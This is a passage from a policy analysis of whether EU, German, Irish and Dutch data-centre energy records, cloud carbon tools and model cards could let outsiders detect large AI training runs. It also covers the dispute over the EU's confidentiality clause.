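Suppose three sites have a combined reported consumption of 1,500 GWh, and the owners of two have published figures of 620 and 510 GWh. The third site must have used 370 GWh. If the same calculation gave 46 GWh for the year before, the third site's consumption rose by 324 GWh, exactly the amount the smaller run uses.

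The method works much less well in a country with many data centres. Ireland is a useful test because Meta and Microsoft both publish figures for large sites there. Meta's Clonee data centre used 954 GWh in 2023. Microsoft's Dublin location used 1,309 GWh in the year to June 2025, but Microsoft has published no earlier figure, so we can only guess how much the location used in 2023. It used about 919 GWh that year if its consumption has since grown at the same rate as Microsoft's total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, or 1,309 GWh if its consumption hasn't grown.

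The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the database gives a total of 4,000 GWh for Ireland in 2023.

| | If Dublin grew with the region (GWh) | If Dublin didn't grow (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed national total | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Meta, Clonee | −954 | −954 |
| Microsoft, Dublin | −919 | −1,309 |
| All other sites | 2,127 | 1,737 |

The two answers differ by 390 GWh, which is more than the smaller run uses. Even the correct answer would combine data from Amazon, Google and every other operator that reported.

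The company figures and the database also measure slightly different things. Microsoft's table leaves out leased sites and the electricity used to test new sites, while the database counts all energy, including fuel.

A worse problem is that the public doesn't know which sites are in the total. If Clonee hadn't reported, subtracting its 954 GWh would understate the other sites' consumption by that amount, which is nearly three times what the smaller run used. A site that reports for the first time the following year can also make the national total jump even though nobody used more electricity. The published number of sites gives some warning of this, but it would stay the same if one site started reporting as another stopped.

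### Energy use hidden in the averages

The published averages may allow a more precise calculation. The regulation weights each average by energy consumption, so a country's average PUE depends on how much energy each size category used:

national average PUE = sum over size categories of (category's share of energy × category's average PUE)

Suppose nearly all of a country's consumption is in two categories, large sites with an average PUE of 1.40 and very large sites with an average of 1.20. If the national average is 1.22, the very large sites used 90% of the energy:

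(1.40 − 1.22) ÷ (1.40 − 1.20) = 0.90

With a national total of 3,000 GWh, that comes to 2,700 GWh. An outsider could then subtract the energy use of published sites from the 2,700 GWh instead of from the national total.

Real countries have more categories, but the regulation also requires averages for water use, reused heat and renewable energy, weighted in the same way, and each average adds an equation. There are four size categories above the 500 kW threshold, so in principle there are enough equations to find every category's share.

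Rounding limits the precision. If the three PUE values above are correct only to two decimal places, the very large sites' share could be from 85% to 95%, or 2,550 to 2,850 GWh. That 300 GWh difference is nearly as large as the smaller run's consumption. The three-site minimum also prevents this calculation for categories with only one or two sites.

### How complete the database is

Most data centres that should report appear not to have done so. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an article by the journalism group Investigate Europe, that only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those eligible, had reported. That implies about 2,140 eligible sites. The Commission also considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

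The article appeared in April 2026, but the count probably comes from the first round of reporting, in 2024. It is unclear how many sites reported in 2025 or 2026. The missing sites could also be smaller than average, in which case the database covers more than 36% of the energy use, but nobody outside the Commission and national authorities can easily check this.

A search for training runs depends on whether the few very large sites reported. An operator the size of Microsoft is easier for an authority to find and pursue than a company with one 600 kW server hall, but the public figures don't show which operators complied.

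The reports don't need an independent audit either. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters of a later draft of the label rules, lists partial auditing only as something the Commission might add after a future review.

### How late the figures appear

National authorities and the Commission get the figures fairly quickly. The 15 May deadline is 135 days after the end of a normal year, so for a 90-day run within one calendar year, it falls 135 to 410 days after the run ends, a delay of about four to thirteen months. The delay for Microsoft's own location table is 12 to 21 months.

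The public has to wait longer, and the regulation sets no deadline for publishing the totals. In July 2025, the European Commission published a report analysing the data from the 2024 reporting round, which describe 2023. That was about 18 months after the year ended. For a 90-day run in 2023, the delay was 18 to 28 months, depending on when the run ended. The Commission's online dashboard may have shown the totals earlier, but it is unclear when they first appeared there.

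### How much frontier training the EU hosts

Very little frontier training probably happens in the EU, although nobody seems to publish a figure. The largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, such as New Carlisle, are in the United States. European developers such as France's Mistral train large models, but it is unclear how much of that training happens in the EU or how close it is in size to the smaller example.

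No European site in Microsoft's or Meta's tables used enough electricity in a year to power the larger run. The smaller run would have needed all of Microsoft's average power in Dublin for three months.

This could change quickly. AlgorithmWatch notes that the Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030, and Schmidt and Joyner report expected investment of €176 billion over five years.

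### The dispute over Article 5(5)

The confidentiality clause has become the most contested part of the regulation. The first draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation on the first phase* (2023), is dated 11 December 2023. According to Schmidt and Joyner, it provided for publishing data in aggregated form but lacked the later clause on individual sites.

Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, responded in early 2024 by proposing the same new article, which would classify all information about individual data centres as confidential. They wanted it to cover freedom-of-information requests as well as routine publication.

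In a submission quoted by AlgorithmWatch, DigitalEurope said a central database raised concerns about "reactive data publication in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs". Microsoft similarly warned about requests from NGOs and wanted the restriction to apply to member states too.

The Commission adopted the regulation in March 2024 with the proposed article's wording almost unchanged. Article 5(5) says that site information "shall be considered confidential information affecting the commercial interests" of owners and operators. It cites the commercial-interest exceptions in two EU laws, on access to EU documents and on access to environmental information. In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the data confidential.

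#### The case against the clause

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

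They mainly object that the clause covers everything. The convention allows authorities to withhold commercially confidential information, but they have to interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Article 5(5) instead treats a site's annual electricity use, floor area and refrigerant type as equally confidential.

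The scholars' case is strongest for information on emissions, which the public has a stronger right to see under both the convention and the EU's environmental-information law. An operator could reply that electricity use is not an emission, because most of the pollution comes from power stations elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for electricity but weaker for fuel burned on site. The scholars' objection to a blanket rule would still stand, because it applies to all environmental information.

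AlgorithmWatch also argues that the Delegated Regulation contradicts the Directive it implements, which a delegated act is not supposed to do. The Directive allows secrecy only as an exception to publication, while the Delegated Regulation makes every site's figures secret.

The reasons the European Commission gives in the regulation don't establish that all the reported information must stay confidential. The Commission cites the Directive's protection of trade secrets and the requirement that the database be public at an aggregated level. But that protection covers only figures that are trade secrets, and a rule about how the database appears to the public doesn't determine what an authority should release on request.

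#### The replies

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission had received many comments about confidentiality and adopted a text that reflected them. Sources close to the matter said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their data.

That fear is plausible, since the Commission depends on companies to fill in the forms. But nearly two thirds of eligible data centres hadn't reported despite the promise of confidentiality. Reporting is also a legal duty, so penalties could be used instead of confidentiality to get companies to report.

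Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking steps to increase openness "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope didn't respond to the journalists.

Operators have a commercial interest in keeping these figures confidential. A competitor could use installed power and computing energy together to work out how full a data centre is, and could infer the size of an AI cluster from a new site's first report. But in July 2026, three months after the article, Microsoft published annual electricity use for 29 locations, including Dublin. That makes it harder to argue that annual energy use is always too sensitive to release, although Microsoft chose how to group its sites and left out the leased ones.

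#### The letter and the legal complaint

In May 2026, thirty-five members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to "delete Microsoft's amendment" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They argued that the Commission had failed to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest. It is unclear whether Roswall replied.

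Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes journalists' freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and their request to the Commission for a sample. The reporters say they met "a wall of silence", but it is unclear whether any country released figures for individual sites.

Lighthouse Reports then filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), it argues that the Commission breaches the convention both in the rules it has written and in how it applies them. If the EU removed the clause, outsiders could request a site's annual energy and installed power, but still not monthly figures.

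### Do operators publish their own figures?

The Directive also provides for operators to publish the figures themselves, which should have made many of these requests unnecessary. Article 5(5) binds the Commission and member states but not the companies. According to the introductory text of the European Commission's regulation, an operator "should make public and communicate to the European database" the figures for each data centre.

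It is unclear how many operators have posted their data online, but apparently few have. Reporters asked 27 governments for the data, which they would have had little reason to do if companies had already published it. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who estimates AI's environmental footprint, told Schmidt and Joyner that "public information is extremely limited".

Microsoft's and Meta's site tables meet only part of the duty. Microsoft's Dublin figure covers July to June rather than the calendar year, and it may combine several data centres that should each have their own figures. Meta's table follows the calendar year, but its latest edition came out six months after the deadline for the EU database.

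Operators can also rely on the Directive's exception for trade secrets, but the Directive contains no general exemption from publishing. Article 5(5) governs what authorities may release, though a company might cite it to argue that all its site figures are trade secrets. Member states would have to challenge that argument, since the Directive leaves it to them to impose the duty to publish.

### The 2026 rating scheme

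The Commission is adding a public label for each data centre, similar to the energy labels on household appliances. It asked for comments on a first draft in March and April 2026. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the scheme. According to Linklaters' summary, the revised draft of July added separate indicators for nuclear energy.

The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026 and published it that day as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period should have ended around 21 November, but it is unclear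 whether either institution objected or asked for more time.

If the scheme goes ahead on the timetable in the drafts, the database will issue the first labels by 15 August 2027. They should be based on figures for 2026, so the reporting delay would be 227 to 502 days (about 7 to 16 months) from the end of a 90-day run carried out that year.

#### What the labels would show

The label in the European Commission's March draft gives the data centre's name, operator, type, location, size category and the month it opened. It grades PUE and water efficiency from A to G and shows what share of the site's energy came from different renewable sources. It also shows whether the site offers services to the grid and whether it could supply waste heat.

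The label doesn't include energy use in kWh or installed power in MW, and none of the main July changes that Linklaters lists would add them. The March draft also keeps Article 5(5), with an exception only for information on the label, in the form shown there.

A training run would seldom change any of this. The "very large" size category has no upper limit, and class A covers every PUE up to 1.15. The hypothetical campus whose PUE fell from 1.10 to 1.07 during the smaller run would have stayed in class A.

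Lighthouse Reports complains that these efficiency ratios "conceal more than they reveal". CCIA, a technology trade association, objects to the scheme for other reasons, which Peters (2026) sets out in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*.

#### How labels could help with subtraction

The labels would still help anyone trying to work out a site's consumption. Every reporting data centre would get one, so the public would know which sites are in each national total. In the Irish example, a reader could check whether Clonee had reported before subtracting it. The labels would also identify new sites and when they opened, though the March draft gives their location only by statistical region, which is usually larger than a municipality.

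Data centres used solely for defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting, so a training run for a country's armed forces could leave no trace in the database.

The renewable percentages could reveal more than the Commission intended. They express each type of renewable energy as a share of the site's total consumption. If an outsider knows the amount of energy behind one of them, the total follows:

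site's total energy = energy from a known contract ÷ that contract's share of the total

Suppose a label says that 80% of a site's energy came from power purchase agreements, and the company's other documents show that those agreements supplied 400 GWh. The site then used about 500 GWh. If the label rounds to the nearest whole percent, the actual figure is between 497 and 503 GWh, so a 324 GWh increase would be obvious.

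Companies sometimes publish such contracts, as Meta did for Clonee in its CDP response for 2022. But a contract that covers several data centres would not give a figure for any one of them. The method also fails if the final label combines contract types or shows only broad bands.

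## National registers and statistics: Germany, with Ireland and the Netherlands for comparison

Germany publishes some of the site figures that are confidential in the EU database. Since mid-August 2026, a public federal register has listed the yearly energy use of several hundred named data centres. Ireland's statistics office reports the country's data-centre consumption by quarter, without naming sites. The Netherlands appears to publish less detail than either.

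### What German operators have to report

The EnEfG covers data centres with a connected power of at least 300 kW, not counting back-up capacity, but excludes sites that mainly link other data centres. These definitions appear in *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), which shows the current law alongside a ministry's draft amendment. The operator is whoever owns the data centre or the co-location space, or has similar rights to use it.

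Section 13 requires operators to send the federal government the data listed in Annex 3 for each data centre, and to publish the same data themselves, by 31 March for the previous calendar year. The annex covers the site's identity and size, its total electricity use, its PUE, and its use of water, renewable power and waste heat. Like the EU's list, it requires yearly figures. Section 14 sets up the federal register.

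The law doesn't specify how operators must publish their figures. According to Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, the German digital industry association Bitkom advises them that a web page or a notice outside the building is enough. Burtscher, who works for the environmental group Umweltinstitut München, reports that spot checks found no data on the websites of operators missing from the register. The checks didn't cover notices outside buildings. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch told Dachwitz (2026), in *Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung*, that the authorities neither check whether operators publish their figures nor punish those that don't.

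The law has a separate category, "operator of information technology", for tenants that keep at least 50 kW of their own servers in someone else's data centre, but the landlord still reports the building's electricity. An AI developer that rents computing time from a cloud company owns no servers there, so it falls into neither category.

### What the register shows

Kolb (2026) explains in *Rechenzentren boomen* that readers can search the register for a data centre and see its energy use, water use and PUE. They can also download the whole dataset and search it by postcode. Operators supply the figures themselves, and some are missing. For example, only three of the 13 data centres listed in Stuttgart have a figure for water.

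By October 2026, 319 data centres appeared under their own names. Another 166 had reported anonymously, according to Burtscher. This suggests that operators could choose whether to be named, which might explain how Germany can publish site figures even though Article 5(5) requires member states to keep them confidential.

It is unclear how many of the 166 invoked trade secrecy, or which hyperscaler sites appear by name. Bothe says the big technology companies have repeatedly stressed that they want to prevent the publication of data on individual sites. At least one well-known site is missing. Kolb couldn't find MU4, a data centre near Munich that the co-location company Equinix is expanding.

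An anonymous entry could still reveal which site it describes if the register lists each site's figures separately. Few companies in Germany run a data centre that could use 900 GWh in a year, so readers could narrow an entry of that size to a few possible owners.

The register's completeness depends on how many sites should be in it. Burtscher estimates 2,000, but that number comes from a count of data centres above 100 kW, well below the legal threshold. A policy paper from the research institute Öko-Institut, written while the law was being prepared, estimated that the rules would cover just under 1,000. The 485 reporting sites are about a quarter of Burtscher's estimate and half of Öko-Institut's. On either estimate, no more than about a third of the sites have public figures under their own names.

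The launch doesn't seem to have persuaded many more operators to report. The economy ministry had counted 482 in early July, according to Dachwitz, only three fewer than in October.

### The example runs at German sites

As with Microsoft's and Meta's site tables, a named site that used less than 324 GWh in 2025 can't have hosted all of the smaller example that year.

Most German data centres are far too small for even the smaller run, which uses 324 GWh. Bitkom estimates that all German data centres together used about 21.3 TWh in 2025. Even if the 485 reporting sites had used all of that, they would have averaged only 44 GWh each, or 5 MW of steady power, which is less than a seventh of what the run uses. At most 65 sites could have used 324 GWh each, and the real number must be much lower because thousands of smaller data centres share the same total.

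The run would therefore put an otherwise ordinary site near the top of the register, but it would be easy to miss in the national total, where it would account for 1.5%. Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) forecasts consumption of about 23 TWh in 2026, an increase more than five times the run's consumption.

The larger run would have used 10% of Germany's data-centre electricity. At its peak, it would also have needed about 1,110 MW of computing equipment, assuming a PUE of 1.2, while Burtscher puts national capacity at about 2,000 MW. Even without the register, it is clear that no German site could plausibly have hosted the run in 2025.

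Kuhn and Vargas (2026), in *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check*, assess 33 much larger German projects, planned or under construction, each with a connected power above 100 MW. As the table shows, a connection of that size doesn't guarantee enough power for the smaller run.

| Connected power (MW) | Most electricity in 90 days (GWh) | Most electricity in a year (GWh) | Room for the smaller run? |
|---|---|---|---|
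| 100 | 216 | 876 | No |
| 150 | 324 | 1,314 | Only at full power throughout |
| 200 | 432 | 1,752 | Yes |

Yearly energy and connected power are more useful together. A site with a 100 MW connection could report 700 GWh, more than twice what the run needs, and still be unable to supply 150 MW. The connection sets a tighter limit than the yearly total unless the site has its own generators, as some may. EdgeConneX, for example, planned to start up its data centre in Maintal, near Frankfurt, before it had a grid connection.

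At least three of the 33 projects belong to Amazon, at Schöneck-Kilianstädten, Massen and Baruth/Mark. Amazon doesn't publish electricity use for individual sites, so the German register could give outsiders figures missing from the company's own reports. But those figures would appear only if Amazon reported under its own name.

Dividing a site's total energy by its PUE also gives the energy its computing equipment used. In the EU database, only officials can see that figure for a single site. Readers will need the register's next edition to see whether a year's figure was unusual, so the first comparison will be possible in 2027 unless the ministry adds figures for earlier years.

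### How late the German figures appear

The legal deadline, 31 March, is only 90 days after the end of the year. For a 90-day run within one calendar year, operators should therefore publish their figures 90 to 365 days after the run ends.

In practice the public waited longer. Taking mid-August as 15 August, the register opened 227 days after the end of 2025, so the delay was 227 to 502 days, or about 7 to 16 months. The register still appeared sooner after year-end than the latest site tables from Meta (323 days) and Microsoft (374 days). For a run that ended on 30 September 2025, the operator's own figure was due after six months, and the register entry appeared after ten and a half months.

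The first edition may not be a good guide to later ones. The Act dates from November 2023, and Germany's environment agency had already described the software for a register and a public dashboard (Umweltbundesamt, 2025). Now that the system is running, the ministry could publish within weeks of the deadline if it wanted to.

### The bill to amend the Act

Parliament may soon narrow these duties. The economy ministry published a draft amendment on 9 April 2026, and the cabinet adopted a revised bill on 24 June. Both are meant to cut national rules back towards the minimum that EU law requires.

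The April draft would raise the threshold from 300 kW of connected power to 500 kW of demand from computing equipment, in line with the EU. It would also drop section 15, on informing customers. The higher threshold wouldn't affect a search for large runs, because a site just below it could use at most 4.4 GWh a year for computing, and the smaller run needs 270 GWh.

A new sentence in section 13 matters far more because it would exempt from publication any information that EU or national law protects as a trade secret or as confidential. Operators would still have to report it to the authorities, according to *German Energy Efficiency Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Bothe said in August that the government still planned to add such an exception.

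The cabinet bill also makes changes that would not affect the energy figures. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, it relaxes the PUE limits for existing data centres and postpones the deadline for 100% renewable electricity from 2027 to 2030. It also drops a proposal from the April draft that would have let a new data centre meet its PUE limit on the basis of its design instead of its measured performance.

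The Bundestag first debated the bill on the night before 25 September, according to Bitkom's statement *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reported that experts were divided ahead of an October committee hearing, with environmental groups on one side and the industry on the other. Burtscher expected the final vote in November. It is unclear whether the vote took place or what the final text says about trade secrets.

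#### The government's reasons

The government is under pressure to act quickly because Germany missed the October 2025 deadline for putting the Energy Efficiency Directive into national law, and the Commission has opened proceedings against it and 25 other member states. Some revision was always likely, because Germany passed its law before the Directive took effect. A Bundestag committee paper on the original bill said that Germany would have to amend the law if it turned out to differ from the Directive.

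The ministry also wants to reduce paperwork and attract new data centres, and Orrick lists stronger confidentiality as one way to do this. The official explanation of the April draft is more cautious than the clause. It says operators may withhold figures only to protect especially sensitive data, and only "within very narrow limits".

Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that when the cabinet adopted the bill, the government promised relief for data centres and the opposition called the bill a step backwards. The government may not be fully united. heise online's *Bundesumweltminister will transparentere Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that in October the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, called for more transparency from data centres.

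#### The industry's reasons

In March 2025, Google emailed the parties negotiating a coalition to object to publishing detailed information for every data centre. It said that doing so was a security risk, put Germany at a disadvantage against other countries and conflicted with the Directive's protection of trade secrets. *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026) quotes the email. The German Datacenter Association had asked in 2024 for data on individual sites to stay confidential.

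In its comments on the April draft, Bitkom (2026) says the German rules for data centres go far beyond what EU law requires. It welcomes the stronger protection for trade secrets and wants the government to abolish the national reporting platform. Operators would then report only to the EU database, which would save them some duplicate work but end public access to data on named sites, unless the EU changed its own confidentiality rule.

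Google's legal argument is weaker than its commercial one, because the Directive also requires operators to publish site figures. German law goes further than the Directive only if a site's yearly energy use is a trade secret. The security argument is hard to assess without knowing which figure would help an attacker. The locations of large data centres are rarely secret, and Microsoft now publishes electricity use by location.

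#### The critics' reasons

Bothe doesn't object to every exception, but considers the one in the German draft too broad, partly because it covers information protected by EU *or* national law, while the Directive says EU *and* national law. German law also defines trade secrets more broadly, so an operator could withhold a figure that the Directive would require it to publish.

Bothe also argues that German law normally weighs a company's interest in secrecy against the public interest. The law on access to environmental information does so explicitly, but the draft doesn't. A legal opinion commissioned by AlgorithmWatch and Umweltinstitut München concludes that energy and water use are not usually trade secrets that deserve protection, even under the new wording. It recommends a balancing test and a duty to explain to the authority why a figure should stay secret.

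Those changes would bring the clause close to what the ministry says it intends, so the dispute is largely about who decides. As drafted, the clause would let an operator declare its figures secret and wait for someone to challenge it. The critics want the operator to justify the secrecy first. Their approach seems much more likely to keep exceptions rare, since the authorities don't appear to check whether operators publish anything now.

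Other campaigners see the bill as a product of lobbying. Eberhardt and Burtscher (2026), in *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz*, accuse the ministry of doing the big technology companies' work for them. Bothe notes that Microsoft, Google and the American co-location company Vantage asked for many of the changes, while most German and European operators had few problems with the existing rules.

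If that is right, the exception could hinder a search for training runs more than the number of lost entries suggests. The few operators with enough power for a frontier run might disappear from the register, while universities and small hosting companies stayed in it under their own names.

### Ireland's quarterly totals

Ireland's Central Statistics Office uses electricity meter data to publish one figure per quarter for the combined consumption of all data centres in the country. These data centres used 6,334 GWh in 2023 and 6,969 GWh in 2024, when the quarterly average was 1,742 GWh.

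If consumption had grown by the same amount every quarter, each quarter would have been about 40 GWh above the last. The smaller run would add 324 GWh to a single quarter, eight times that increase, and the total would drop back in the next. If the run were split evenly across two quarters, it would add 162 GWh to each, still four times the usual quarterly increase. In the yearly figures, 324 GWh would be only about half of the usual annual increase.

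Real growth is less even than that because large data centres open in stages, and a big new building could cause a jump of the same size.

The larger run would use more electricity in 90 days than all of Ireland's data centres did in an average quarter of 2024. Even split across two quarters, it would have used more than 60% of the country's data-centre electricity in both. The national figures therefore rule out such a run in Ireland that year, except at a site that generated its own power, because the office counts only electricity that passes through grid meters.

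The Irish figures are quarterly, but they do not come out much sooner. The office publishes all four quarters of a year together, in recent years around July. If it publishes on 15 July, the figures covering a 90-day run within one calendar year appear between 196 days (about 6 months) after the run ends, if it ends in late December, and 471 days (about 15 months), if it ends in late March.

The subtraction tried on the EU database used an invented national figure, but it can be repeated with Ireland's actual total, which was 6,334 GWh in 2023. Subtracting Meta's Clonee site and either of the two estimates for Microsoft's Dublin location leaves 4,071 to 4,461 GWh for everyone else, including Amazon, Google and every co-location company. That remainder is at least twelve times the energy of the smaller run.

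### The Netherlands

Dutch operators report under the same Directive, through the Netherlands Enterprise Agency. Statistics Netherlands has published yearly totals for the electricity supplied to the country's data centres. It is unclear whether the government has also released the figures that operators report for individual sites.

Without them, Dutch statistics give only a yearly total, as in Germany, for the whole country, as in Ireland. That total can rule out a very large run, but it can't show whether or where consumption rose for three months and then fell. Company reports such as Microsoft's location table are then more informative than anything the state publishes.

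### Time step against place

A run stands out most when the record covers little besides the run itself:

relative rise = run's electricity in the period ÷ other electricity in the same period and place

The table applies this to the smaller run at a hypothetical site that otherwise draws a steady 100 MW. In this example, the run lasts exactly one quarter and all of its electricity adds to the total.

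| Record | Time step | Place | Without the run (GWh) | With the run (GWh) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German national total | Year | Country | 21,300 | 21,624 | 1.5% |
| Irish statistics | Quarter | Country | 1,742 | 2,066 | 19% |
| German register | Year | Site | 876 | 1,200 | 37% |
| Quarterly site record | Quarter | Site | 216 | 540 | 150% |

Ireland does well in this comparison partly because it is small. Quarterly figures for Germany would raise the run's share from 1.5% to only about 6%, while site-level figures raise it to 37%. Geographic detail therefore increases the run's share more than frequent reporting does.

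Quarterly or monthly records would help to explain the rise, because they would separate a training run from steady inference, which yearly records can't do. Monthly figures are better than quarterly ones, since few runs begin and end with a quarter.

The best of these combinations is therefore monthly or quarterly figures for a named site, which none of the three countries appears to publish. In Ireland, an outsider can partly make up for this by combining records. Suppose national consumption rose by 324 GWh in the second quarter and fell back in the third, and Meta's next site table showed an unexplained rise of the same size at Clonee. The quarterly figures would suggest when the electricity was used, and Meta's annual figure would suggest where. Two separate changes could still produce the same pattern, and on Meta's latest timetable the site table would be published almost eleven months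 after the year ended.

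## Figures tied to one customer, one model or one run

Site registers and national statistics break down electricity use by place and time, but not by user. A few other records identify the user, or even the model, but most go to the customer or a regulator. The public ones usually depend on what a developer chooses to publish.

### German statements to customers

Since 1 January 2024, section 15 of the EnEfG has required data-centre operators that sell services to tell each customer how much energy per year is directly attributable to them. If a developer carried out the smaller example run at a German site and used nothing else there that year, its statement would show 324 GWh with cooling and electrical losses included, or 270 GWh without them, at a PUE of 1.2. The text in the federal law gazette, *Gesetz zur Steigerung der Energieeffizienz und zur Änderung des Energiedienstleistungsgesetzes*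 (2023), doesn't make clear whether to include these losses, and it sets no deadline or format for the statement.

Many AI developers would not receive a statement. In a co-location building, the landlord has to tell a cloud company how much energy its servers used, but section 15 doesn't require the cloud company to pass on a share of that figure to a developer renting the servers. A cloud company that owns the building does have to inform its customers.

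Operators risk little by ignoring the duty in section 15, because the Act doesn't list this as an offence. It does set a fine of up to €50,000 for failing to send the government the data for the register.

A developer already knows when it trained a model, so the statement would mostly be useful to an auditor, investor or regulator who asked to see it, who would then have a figure from someone other than the developer. But the yearly total would still combine the training run with any experiments and inference at the same site.

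The German government wants to abolish these statements. Its June bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would delete section 15, and the only stated reason is to cut red tape. AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected to the same deletion in the April draft, arguing that customers need the figures to use computing more efficiently and to report their own indirect emissions under EU rules.

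Under the bill, the government could also publish or share a site's figures only in aggregated, anonymous form, unless the operator agrees. According to the official explanation, the federal register already works this way, so operators presumably agreed to the entries that name them. The bill makes an exception for research, so researchers might be able to see figures for individual sites that the public can't.

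### Carbon tools for cloud customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft give their cloud customers online tools that estimate the emissions from each customer's usage. These estimates are much more detailed than the companies' public reports and come out much sooner.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | Month | Month | Month |
| Available after the month ends | 15 to 21 days | Usually within 21 days | By the 19th day |
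| Location-based emissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market-based emissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breakdown | Region and service | Project, product and region | Resource and location |

Amazon's figures used to arrive up to three months late, but the company shortened the delay in December 2025 (AWS, 2025). It had added location-based emissions in June 2025 (*Customer Carbon Footprint Tool now includes location-based emissions*, 2025). *What is Azure carbon optimization (Preview)* gives Microsoft's timetable and states that its tool covers only the last 12 months, compared with 38 months for Amazon's.

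A monthly record can show part of a run before the run is over. If the smaller run began on 1 July, the July figure would be ready by about 21 August, with more than five weeks of training still to go. The September figure would be ready by about 21 October, 23 days after the run ended on 28 September. The customer could then see three high months followed by a drop, a pattern that yearly totals don't show.

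The tools report tonnes of emissions rather than MWh, so a reader has to divide location-based emissions by the grid's carbon intensity to estimate electricity use. This is a little harder with Google's tool, which uses hourly grid factors, according to its release notes. Suppose the grid averages 0.45 t/MWh during the smaller run but 0.375 t/MWh over the year. The run would then produce 48,600 tonnes in a 30-day month, and a reader who divided by the yearly average would get 130 GWh instead of the actual 108 GWh.

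Market-based figures are much less useful for this. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a large customer's complaint that the first version of Amazon's tool would show zero emissions wherever renewable purchases covered a region. Microsoft's tool still has this problem because, according to a Microsoft support note, it doesn't offer location-based data.

Microsoft's regional totals indicate how misleading the result could be. If the tool applied each region's average market-based emissions for the year to June 2025, it would assign the smaller run about 19 tonnes of emissions in North America and about 121,000 tonnes in Asia, even though the run would use the same amount of electricity in both places.

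The tools also allocate emissions to customers instead of reporting meter readings for each one. AWS calculates emissions for each site, combines them by region and then allocates them to server racks as a step towards the customer's share. Microsoft bases the share on how long a customer used computing, storage and networking. A method based on time may not fully distinguish between a chip at full power and one that a customer has reserved but barely uses. This matters more for machines reserved between runs than for training, which keeps chips busy.

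Google has more detailed data internally than the monthly emissions figures it gives customers. According to *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how Google allocates emissions, in 2020 the company began developing hourly figures for electricity use by product and location. If Google separates its products finely enough, those figures might show the long, flat load of a training run directly.

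Changes in accounting can also alter a customer's figures. In *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*, Google Cloud warns that new methods or data may change current and past figures. According to a Google Cloud notice, it delayed its July 2026 update by a month to include hourly clean-energy certificates. A customer could therefore mistake a revised market-based figure for a change in its workload.

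Outsiders can't see any of this unless the customer shares it. In Google's tool, even the customer's employees need permission to view the billing account. Customers can add the tonnes to the scope 3 emissions in their annual reports, but those reports don't show the monthly pattern or the split by project.

### Energy published for single models

Some developers publish figures for a particular model, usually in a paper or a model card, which is a document describing the model and how they made it. Unlike the electricity records in the earlier comparisons, these figures are for an identified workload, but the developers seldom say which site ran it.

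Meta published figures of this kind for several generations of its Llama models. *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* (Touvron et al., 2023) estimates that training the largest model used 449 MWh and that the whole project, including about five months of development, used 2,638 MWh. The largest model's final run was therefore only 17% of the total, so a figure for one run can leave out most of the electricity used to develop a family of models.

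The model card for Llama 3.1-405B (2024) gives 30.84 million H100-hours, a chip power of 700 W and 8,930 tonnes of location-based emissions. Beside them it gives market-based emissions of zero. The chip-hours are the best starting point for estimating the electricity. This calculation uses the factors from Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate, with Meta's PUE of 1.08:

1. Chips at full power: 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 GWh
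2. With the other hardware: 21.6 × 2.03 = 43.8 GWh
3. With cooling and electrical losses: 43.8 × 1.08 = 47.3 GWh
4. At three quarters of peak power: 47.3 × 0.75 = 35.5 GWh

The smaller example run uses about nine times as much. The result is also lower than the 48 GWh that a constant 22 MW would add up to over 90 days, probably because Epoch AI's 22 MW is close to peak power rather than an average.

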